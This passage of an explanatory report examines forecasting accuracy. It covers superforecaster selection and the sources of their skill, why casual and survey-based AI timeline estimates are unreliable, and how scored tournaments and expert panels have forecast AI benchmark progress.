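The same study measured effort among 743 people who forecast in both years. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.49 with how often they updated, 0.30 with how long they spent on a question before forecasting, and 0.22 each with intelligence and political knowledge. The number of questions people attempted made no significant difference.

Part of the advantage of updating comes from forecasting later, when the question is easier. When the researchers analysed only first forecasts, frequent updaters were no more accurate than equally able people who rarely updated, while the other associations with accuracy remained strong. Casual predictions are nearly always first guesses, so they miss this benefit no matter who makes them.

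Time spent is harder to interpret. The project assigned forecasters to teams at random, and team members spent longer on questions and were more accurate, so being on a team caused some of the extra effort. But teammates also shared news and argued with one another, which would have helped even without the extra time.

Diligent people also differ from others in ways that organisers do not control. Frequent updaters scored higher on the reasoning test and knew more about politics. They may have enjoyed the tournament more because they were good at it, or learned more politics because they enjoyed it. A good score may also keep people coming back. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that 20,000 people volunteered for the fourth year after a radio interview with a superforecaster. Many gave up when they saw how much work it was, and about 5,000 forecasters remained at the end.

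The prediction contests on Astral Codex Ten come closest to comparing quick forecasts with researched ones. In 2022, entrants could spend at most five minutes researching each question. *Who Predicted 2022* reports that prediction markets beat 506 of the 508 entrants, but notes that the comparison was unfair because traders could do as much research as they liked. The markets also combined many people's opinions, which would have given them an advantage even with equal research.

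The 2023 contest had separate quick and researched stages. In Blind Mode, according to *ACX 2023 prediction contest* (2024), entrants again had five minutes per question and could not look at other people's predictions. About 3,300 people entered. Astral Codex Ten's *Stage 2 of Prediction Contest* then invited people to use any resources, including their own research and existing prediction markets. *Who Predicted 2023*, also from Astral Codex Ten, explains that the 460 people who entered this Full Mode also received all of the Blind Mode answers. Someone could have made a good entry by averaging those answers without reading any news. Full Mode entrants were also probably keener than the rest, because they had volunteered for extra work.

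An advantage for Full Mode could have any of several causes. A cleaner experiment would give each person five minutes on some questions and an hour on others, assigned at random.

### Choosing superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project ranked its forecasters at the end of each season, by Brier score in the polls and by earnings in the markets. It invited the top 2% of each group to become superforecasters the next season. The superforecasters joined elite teams, and Luckbox quotes Mellers calling the selection and the teams together "our best, strongest intervention".

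If luck had helped some superforecasters into the top 2%, their scores should have fallen towards the average the next year (regression to the mean). Tetlock and colleagues report no such fall, but AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports some, with roughly 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next.

Both could be right. The project changed the superforecasters' circumstances when it chose them, and the change may have made up for the luck they lost. They worked with other excellent forecasters, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* says that they were more likely than members of other groups to share news and ask teammates questions. Being called superforecasters may also have motivated them, and Tetlock and colleagues planned experiments to test how well they would have done without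 the title. Mellers and her colleagues on the project concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

Forecasters who were not promoted to superforecaster clearly regressed toward the mean. Atanasov and colleagues found that their rankings in consecutive seasons had a correlation of 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. At those correlations, a forecaster who ranked above 80% of the others one season would, on average, rank above only about 61% the next in polls and about 56% in markets. The market correlation may be lower because one large bet can largely determine a trader's ranking for the season. Because these correlations exclude superforecasters, they probably understate how much skill persists.

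Track records distinguish groups of forecasters more reliably than individuals. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted an average of only 15. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. Individual rankings can depend on the scoring method. When Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* announced the results of the 2023 contest under a new scoring algorithm, the list of winners changed, although the forecasts had not.

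### Better people or better systems

Atanasov and colleagues also asked how much an organiser gains by choosing better forecasters compared with improving the system those forecasters use. In the tournament's fourth year, they compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters on 136 questions, in both markets and team polls.

| Forecast | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
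| Team polls, plain average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team polls, weighted and extremised | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Choosing superforecasters reduced the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, by about 21%, while the difference between markets and polls could easily be chance. A plain average of 139 superforecasters' predictions beat the best statistical combination of predictions from 430 ordinary forecasters. Even two superforecaster teams (24 to 28 people) averaged a Brier score of 0.176. Nearly all of the advantage came from discrimination, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't, because in the polls both groups were about equally well calibrated.

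These comparisons were not randomized, though. The superforecasters had already forecast for at least one season, while 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that year, so some of the gap may be experience. Superforecasters in the markets traded independently and were still 20% more accurate than ordinary traders, so elite teammates can't explain the whole gap. Motivation might explain some of it, since the project paid for superforecasters to attend workshops.

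In an earlier season, superforecasters who had already spent a year in elite teams had Brier scores 0.025 better than newly promoted ones from solo polls. They may have learned something during that year, or the returning group may have contained fewer lucky people because the least committed had had a chance to drop out.

### Bias, noise and missing information

The top forecasters may be better because they know more, make fewer careless errors, or lean less in one direction. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to separate these explanations. They illustrate it with a game in which someone tosses two fair coins and forecasters predict whether both will land heads, which has a 25% chance.

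| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coins are fair | 25% | 0.375 |
| Learns how the first coin landed | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |
| Wrongly thinks each coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% | 0.399 |
| Mistakes an unrelated coin for the first one | 0% or 50% | 0.500 |

The second forecaster has more *information*. The third has a *bias*, a consistent error in one direction. The fourth's forecasts contain *noise*, variation unrelated to the outcome. The second and fourth forecasters give the same two answers equally often, but the fourth would do just as well by always saying 50%.

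Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The effect of reducing bias depends on how much noise there is, so they averaged each improvement's effect over every order in which bias, noise and information could improve. The table shows how much of the comparison group's Brier score each improvement removed.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
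|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teams, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teams, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters instead of untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The project designed its training to reduce biases, but the training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. This fits the results of Moore and colleagues better than it appears to, because overconfidence counts as noise in the model. Bias in the model means overestimating or underestimating the likelihood of change, and most groups overestimated it.

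Superforecasters were better in all three ways, though the evidence is weakest for bias, with a 73% probability that they were less biased than trained teams. The model doesn't account for all of their advantage. Its three parts add up to a 47% improvement over untrained people working alone, but superforecasters' actual Brier score was less than half as high, at 0.16 compared with 0.38 (converted).

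Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe more to discipline than to clever readings of the news. That may be true of individuals, but it seems to conflict with the results for crowds. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. If superforecasters were mainly less noisy, averaging the predictions of 430 ordinary forecasters should have removed most of their lead, but it didn't. Superforecasters probably also had better or fresher information, or shared fewer of the crowd's mistakes.

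Noise matters more when someone hears a single prediction, such as over dinner, because there are no others to average it with.

### Does the skill survive without a score?

The evidence that scoring identifies good forecasters suggests that a superforecaster's offhand prediction is more accurate than a stranger's. Intelligence, political knowledge and training all predicted the accuracy of first forecasts, and people keep these after they leave a tournament.

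Some studies show that skill carries over from one scored setting to another. Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who became superforecasters by making money in the markets did about as well in team polls as those promoted from polls, although only 21 had come from the markets. Skill also seems to help when forecasters have little time. In the 2022 Astral Codex Ten contest, the combined forecast of 12 superforecasters beat 97% of participants, with at most five minutes of research per question. Some of that advantage came from combining 12 people's forecasts, but according to the post, crowds of skilled people did better than crowds in general.

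All of these people still expected to be scored. None of these studies graded what superforecasters say when they think nobody is keeping track, so how much accuracy they lose is unknown. By a rough calculation, if superforecasters speaking casually lost half of their advantage over untrained people working alone, they would score about 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 (converted) that members of trained teams achieved on the same questions while being scored.

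Removing the leaderboard might not make forecasts worse in every way. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters pushed their forecasts too close to zero in the last ten days of a question, and suspected that the forecasters were trying to win. If so, they would have no reason to do this without a leaderboard.

A stranger's casual forecast comes with no track record, and the stranger's opinion of their own expertise is a poor substitute. Moore and colleagues asked forecasters to rate their expertise on each question, and the ratings had little to do with accuracy. A track record is a better guide, but mainly for questions like the ones that produced it. The tournament's questions were mostly about politics and economics and usually closed within a year, so a superforecaster's record supports their guess about next spring's election more than their guess about advanced AI.

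## How reliable are casual estimates of when advanced AI will arrive?

An *AI timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, given as a date or as the probability of reaching it by a date. The level is often *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Hardly anyone scores these estimates. Most of the dates are still in the future, and when one passes, people can still disagree about whether AI has reached the stated level.

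### Four kinds of unscored timeline

Most of the dates that reach the public come from interviews, talks and posts. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report*, and the 2026 edition ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), notes that Benaich grades his own predictions every year. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But he did not define AGI, so he will have to choose a definition when he grades this prediction next year.

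Estimates of when AGI will arrive can depend heavily on how the forecaster defines it. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, and gave a median date of 2050. Someone could agree with that date and still expect AI to meet a looser definition by 2027.

Public statements also tend to lack a probability. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, may arrive as soon as 2027. Someone could say that whether they thought the chance was 5% or 95%, and they would not have been wrong if nothing happened in 2027.

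People who answer a one-off survey get a definition of advanced AI and have to state probabilities or dates. But they usually spend little time on each question and never learn how accurate they were. They are in much the same position as the political scientists who forecast threats to American democracy for years before anyone scored their predictions.

Other timelines are figures people repeat from elsewhere, often without the original definition, probability or date. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) has a table of leading experts' AGI predictions that lists 2028–2030 for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and gives the source as "various statements". Old figures can also look new. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, but the copy Müller posted on a preprint server has a submission date of August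 2025.

The most careful timelines come from people who build a model, publish their reasoning and revise it, as in the scenario *AI 2027*. These forecasters define their milestones and answer to critics for how they reasoned, which is a form of process accountability, but they lack a record of results. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, process-accountable forecasters explained their forecasts well without being especially accurate. A detailed model may therefore persuade readers more than its accuracy justifies.

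### Two dates for nearly the same event

Casual estimates can show signs of unreliability before any predicted date arrives. AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants and is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). It asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do so for every *occupation*. For both questions, respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

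| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should be no later than the one for every task, but in 2023 it was 69 years later.

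Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups' estimates differed by several decades. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this could explain so large a gap only if researchers thought a major disruption was very likely. The earlier questions seem a more promising explanation. Before giving their final date, the people asked about occupations had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may have made the obstacles more vivid. An earlier version by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) adds that some people may have ignored the instructions and thought about adoption.

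The format of the question also affected the answers. The researchers asked a random half of the participants for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half for its probability within a set number of years. The first group put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

The raw answers also depend on how the question is asked. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that people asked when advanced AI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years, while people asked for the probability that it would arrive within 20 years gave a median of 30%. Neither format is known to be more accurate.

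Together, the two effects produce a very wide range of estimates. In the probability format, the median estimate was a 2% chance that machines could do every occupation within 20 years and a 30% chance that they could do every task. If machines can do every occupation and every task by 2043, these forecasts will have Brier scores of 1.92 and 0.98, respectively.

Some answers look careless. The median estimate of the number of years until an even chance of automating every occupation was 70, but the average was about 784,000, so somebody must have typed an enormous number. This resembles the wild inflation forecasts that Drobot and colleagues got from people who were paid a flat fee. But a researcher who thought the answer was "never" might have typed a huge number to make that point.

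Adamczewski found that people who quote the survey report the task date far more widely than the occupation date. When he combined the two questions and took the median, the year with an even chance of full automation was 2073 instead of 2047. In his analysis, the middle half of experts' estimates of the chance of full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%, so "experts expect it by 2047" leaves out how much they disagreed.

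Wording also affects forecasts about AI's dangers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey on the risk of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events, gave odds of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

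### Who answers, and when

In surveys of AI researchers, the forecast date for AI outperforming humans at every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Forecasts should change when important news arrives, and ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey added researchers from more conferences, but that doesn't explain the shift, because their opinions were similar to those of the other participants.

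The size of the shift is still odd, because the dates researchers expected for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a history essay, moved earlier by an average of only one year. Their expected date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and then 48 years earlier within about fifteen months. An estimate that moves that much probably reflects the mood in the field as well as the evidence.

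Results also depend on whom the researchers ask. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey at three AI conferences, in which the choice of conference significantly affected every forecast. People at the conference on human-level AI expected it soonest and were the least uncertain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to reach human level by 2030.

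*High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter on a survey of Americans, reports that the public gave an even chance of such AI by 2026, while the median expert in a separate survey said 2061. At the end of 2026, no machines can do nearly every job yet. If they can before about 2043, the public's date will have been closer than the experts'. This would not show that the public knew more about AI, because people who expect everything soon will do well whenever progress is fast.

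### Predictions that had time to fail

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The predictions often differed by fifty years or more. The most common was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 predictions they classified as expert and 13 of the 33 they classified as non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern.

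A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make their work seem important, but far enough away that they may have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

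Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, not whether the person making it was an expert. As a result, some people appeared in both groups, including Ray Kurzweil and the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been an error.

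Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the results.

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers who work on AGI are the most optimistic of the groups. They may know more, or optimists may be more likely to choose that work. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead appeared in every group except the last group, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

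The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the group excludes everyone who gave a later date, such as 2050. People who publish a date may also be unusually optimistic. In Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and Armstrong and Sotala counted the whole survey as one prediction.

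### Milestones that arrived early and late

The AI Impacts surveys can be checked more directly because they also cover narrower milestones. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could achieve it within a year. For tasks, the dates below are those by which the estimated chance of feasibility was 50%.

| Milestone | Survey | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Achieved by about 2023 |
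| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Still in the future for the 2023 respondents |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Achieved by 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Achieved in 2026 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet |

The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2023 dates are calculated from the waiting times in the earlier version of Grace and colleagues' paper.

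The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, more than 1,000 researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Between 2023 and 2024, the expected date had moved about four years later, even though AI's breakthroughs in mathematics were less than two years away.

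The survey's results were also slow to appear. When AlexChalk asked for recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied in July 2025 that they "should be out soon". AI Impacts posted them around September 2026, the month of the Millennium result, so the mathematics forecast was out of date almost as soon as it was published.

Researchers have not always predicted dates that were too late. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 survey, the later surveys gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for 3. Researchers also came to expect automation later for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, and sooner for AI researchers.

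Casual AI forecasts err in both directions. They tend, roughly, to expect machines to do physical work too soon and intellectual work too late. A single curve let Little improve the political scientists' forecasts because nearly all of them erred in the same direction. No single correction would work for AI forecasts, and an estimate of when machines will do "everything" combines both kinds of error.

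### Records that stay put and records that move

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has predicted since about 2010 that advanced AI will arrive around 2028. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he kept his earlier estimate for human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%.

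It sounds as if Legg has made the same forecast for fifteen years, but he hasn't. He described his 2011 estimate as log-normal, a curve with a long tail of late dates. By a rough calculation, it implied about a 46% chance of human-level AI by late November 2026 and a 54% chance by the end of 2027. Someone who still believed that curve, and had seen no AGI, would now give it a chance of

(54% − 46%) / (100% − 46%) ≈ 15%

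of arriving in the next thirteen months. Legg's figure is more than four times as high. Recent progress must have made him much more confident, or "Minimal AGI" is an easier target than the human-level AI he had in mind in 2011. His record is impressive if AGI arrives on time, since few researchers expected it so early in 2011. But it would be one success, on a question whose wording has changed.

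*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes AI automating AI research and overtaking people by the end of 2027. Todd points out that the scenario shows what the group thought most likely, and that its median date was later. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less can call 2027 the most likely year while giving other dates an 85% chance. The group has also publicly changed its dates.

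Kokotajlo explained this on X in late 2025, writing that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when it published the scenario and were by then a bit longer still, at around 2030. Lee reports that in one of the group's regular updates, in April 2026, Kokotajlo's date was 2028, this time for an "automated coder", meaning AI that can take over the coding at an AI company. Another update found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, what the scenario describes by the end of 2027 would happen between about spring 2028 and spring 2029.

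These details are easily lost when other people repeat the date. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. By October that news was nine months old, and the group had published new dates. Kokotajlo also said that 2027 had not been his median. A reader would have thought that he had just become much more pessimistic.

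Frequent revision is usually a good sign, as it was in the IARPA tournaments. But forecasters there could learn from hundreds of resolved questions, whereas Kokotajlo's group has to judge from partial evidence whether it is responding to news or overreacting. At least some of the scenario's predictions have come due. Its forecast for the largest AI company's revenue in September 2026 was $38 billion a year, and Todd puts the leading company's figure at about $65 billion.

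### Interests on both sides

The leaders of AI companies gain when investors, customers and recruits believe that powerful AI is near. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show how wrong the claims are.

AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and counted one as correct. That prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. If the forecasters had given each of the five a 90% chance, their average Brier score would be 1.30, far worse than if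 they had always said 50%.

Todd is more generous, arguing that over the eighteen months to October 2026, company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while almost everyone else expected progress to be slower than it was. Someone who expected leaders' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well. Both assessments can be right, because the website's organisers hold people to a deadline while Todd gives credit for a near miss. For instance, AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so Amodei's error was partly one of timing.

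Neither assessment is very rigorous. The website tracks only 11 predictions and picks the "loudest" ones, which are probably bolder than average. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so fast progress supports his earlier view, although he also lists the forecasts he got wrong. A rule that works for six-month promises may not work for longer ones. If things take up to three times as long as promised, a six-month forecast could be up to a year late and a ten-year forecast up to twenty years late.

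Company leaders may also know more than their critics. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading labs. Many interviewees expected the labs to keep their most capable models for internal use. Lab employees could be more optimistic because they have seen better systems, because they own shares, or because people who believe in rapid progress apply for those jobs. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

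Critics have interests too. Someone known for saying that AI is overhyped gets invitations, readers and book contracts for it, and would lose some of them by changing sides. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted the coming progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Schmidt was right, even though he has money in AI and Marcus is independent of the industry.

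Sceptics have one advantage in an unscored debate. Someone who says every year that AGI is not coming soon will seem right until it arrives, but a prediction that it will arrive in a particular year can be shown wrong when that year ends.

Both sides therefore have a reputation at stake, but reputation is a loose form of outcome accountability because nobody counts all of the predictions. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as a miss. He later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and people still ask him when advanced AI will arrive. His reputation rests on his research, so a bad forecast does it little harm, and it is a poor guide to how accurate his next forecast will be.

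## How accurate have scored forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2022, three large projects have collected scored forecasts of AI progress. Their forecasters predicted AI test scores a year ahead fairly well, but mostly underestimated AI progress over longer periods.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

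By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results AI later achieved on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition-style mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
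| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected much slower progress than occurred. If the olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 1.91 and the experts 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible.

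The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would shift the odds in the experts' favour by a factor of about 65. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and one result shifts the odds by a factor of only about 3.

The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there they were less accurate. They forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting rapid change made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, which may partly explain why the two groups scored almost the same overall.

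Superforecasters earned their title on political questions, where expecting things to stay much as they are is a good habit. That habit works badly for AI benchmarks, where scores can go from very low to nearly perfect in a few years.

### The public and two simple rules

The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median tournament participant's, about the level of someone in the bottom 3% of the tournament.

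This gap would be useful evidence about scoring if the public had no reward for accuracy, but the institute did not explain in either of its two announcements how it paid them. Even if they received a flat fee, that would be only one of several differences between the two groups. According to Williams, the public sample consisted of college graduates, largely from the UK and US, who answered some of the tournament's questions in a survey. The tournament's participants were superforecasters and specialists who had months to work on their forecasts and heard other people's arguments.

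Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did better than the individual participants. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Predicting no change would have done badly on the AI tests.

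The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views on long-term risks to trust. They found almost no correlation between that accuracy and participants' views on long-term risks. This was a fairly weak test, because 38 questions on mixed subjects don't separate participants of similar ability very well. The participants who gave high estimates of the risk of catastrophe may still turn out to be better or worse forecasters than the rest.

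### Forecasting one year ahead

The online publication AI Digest asked people around the start of 2025 what AI would achieve by the end of the year. The 421 respondents mostly came from its newsletter and its posts on X. AI Digest later ranked the respondents, and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third.

The table shows the benchmark results reported by Epoch AI. The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3, which some early respondents may not have seen because the organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after its release.

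| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

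The median forecast was closer to the actual result than a prediction of no change on all five benchmarks. On the four with percentage scores, its average error was 10 points, compared with 30 for the no-change prediction. Some of this accuracy comes from taking the median of 421 answers and from forecasting only a year ahead.

The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Based on some respondents' explanations, Epoch AI suspects that respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which would attract scrutiny. If so, respondents were forecasting companies' behaviour as well as AI's abilities.

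The respondents had more trouble with questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the right figure gives only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

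Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' risks. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.52, slightly worse than always saying 50%. The fourth question, about persuasion, had a clear rule, but nobody could score it because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.

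The survey also offers a rare comparison of forecasting accuracy among people with different AI timelines. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was small and could easily be chance. A year of benchmark scores therefore did little to show whose timeline was right. Even people who agree about next year's scores can disagree about what they mean, because some think benchmarks are a poor measure of whether AI can do a whole job.

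### A panel of experts with prizes

The largest scored record of AI forecasts will probably come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's first three surveys, which drew answers from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people who work at AI companies and policy researchers.

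Experts receive about $167 for each survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The institute also gives prizes for the best written explanations and for accuracy, which it measures with the Brier score and other proper scoring rules. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top forecasters could still encourage people to exaggerate, as Lichtendahl and Winkler found.

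Despite the prizes, the experts don't seem to spend very long on their forecasts. The median expert took 44 minutes to complete a survey of five or six questions, or seven to nine minutes for each forecast and its explanation. Superforecasters took about twice as long. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, describes his forecasts as "formal (if rushed)". Experts also get little feedback at first, because most questions won't resolve for years.

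The experts who take part aren't typical of those the institute wanted. Only about 7% of the people on its main lists completed a survey. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the original list but 8% of the respondents, so people who may have seen unreleased systems are underrepresented. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results, but it can't correct for employees who declined because they knew something they couldn't share.

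### Forecasts that events overtook

AI has already reached or nearly reached several results that the median expert expected much later.

| Question | When asked | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Summer 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
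| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a human expert | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The FrontierMath result comes from Todd. The programming forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the software forecasts come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

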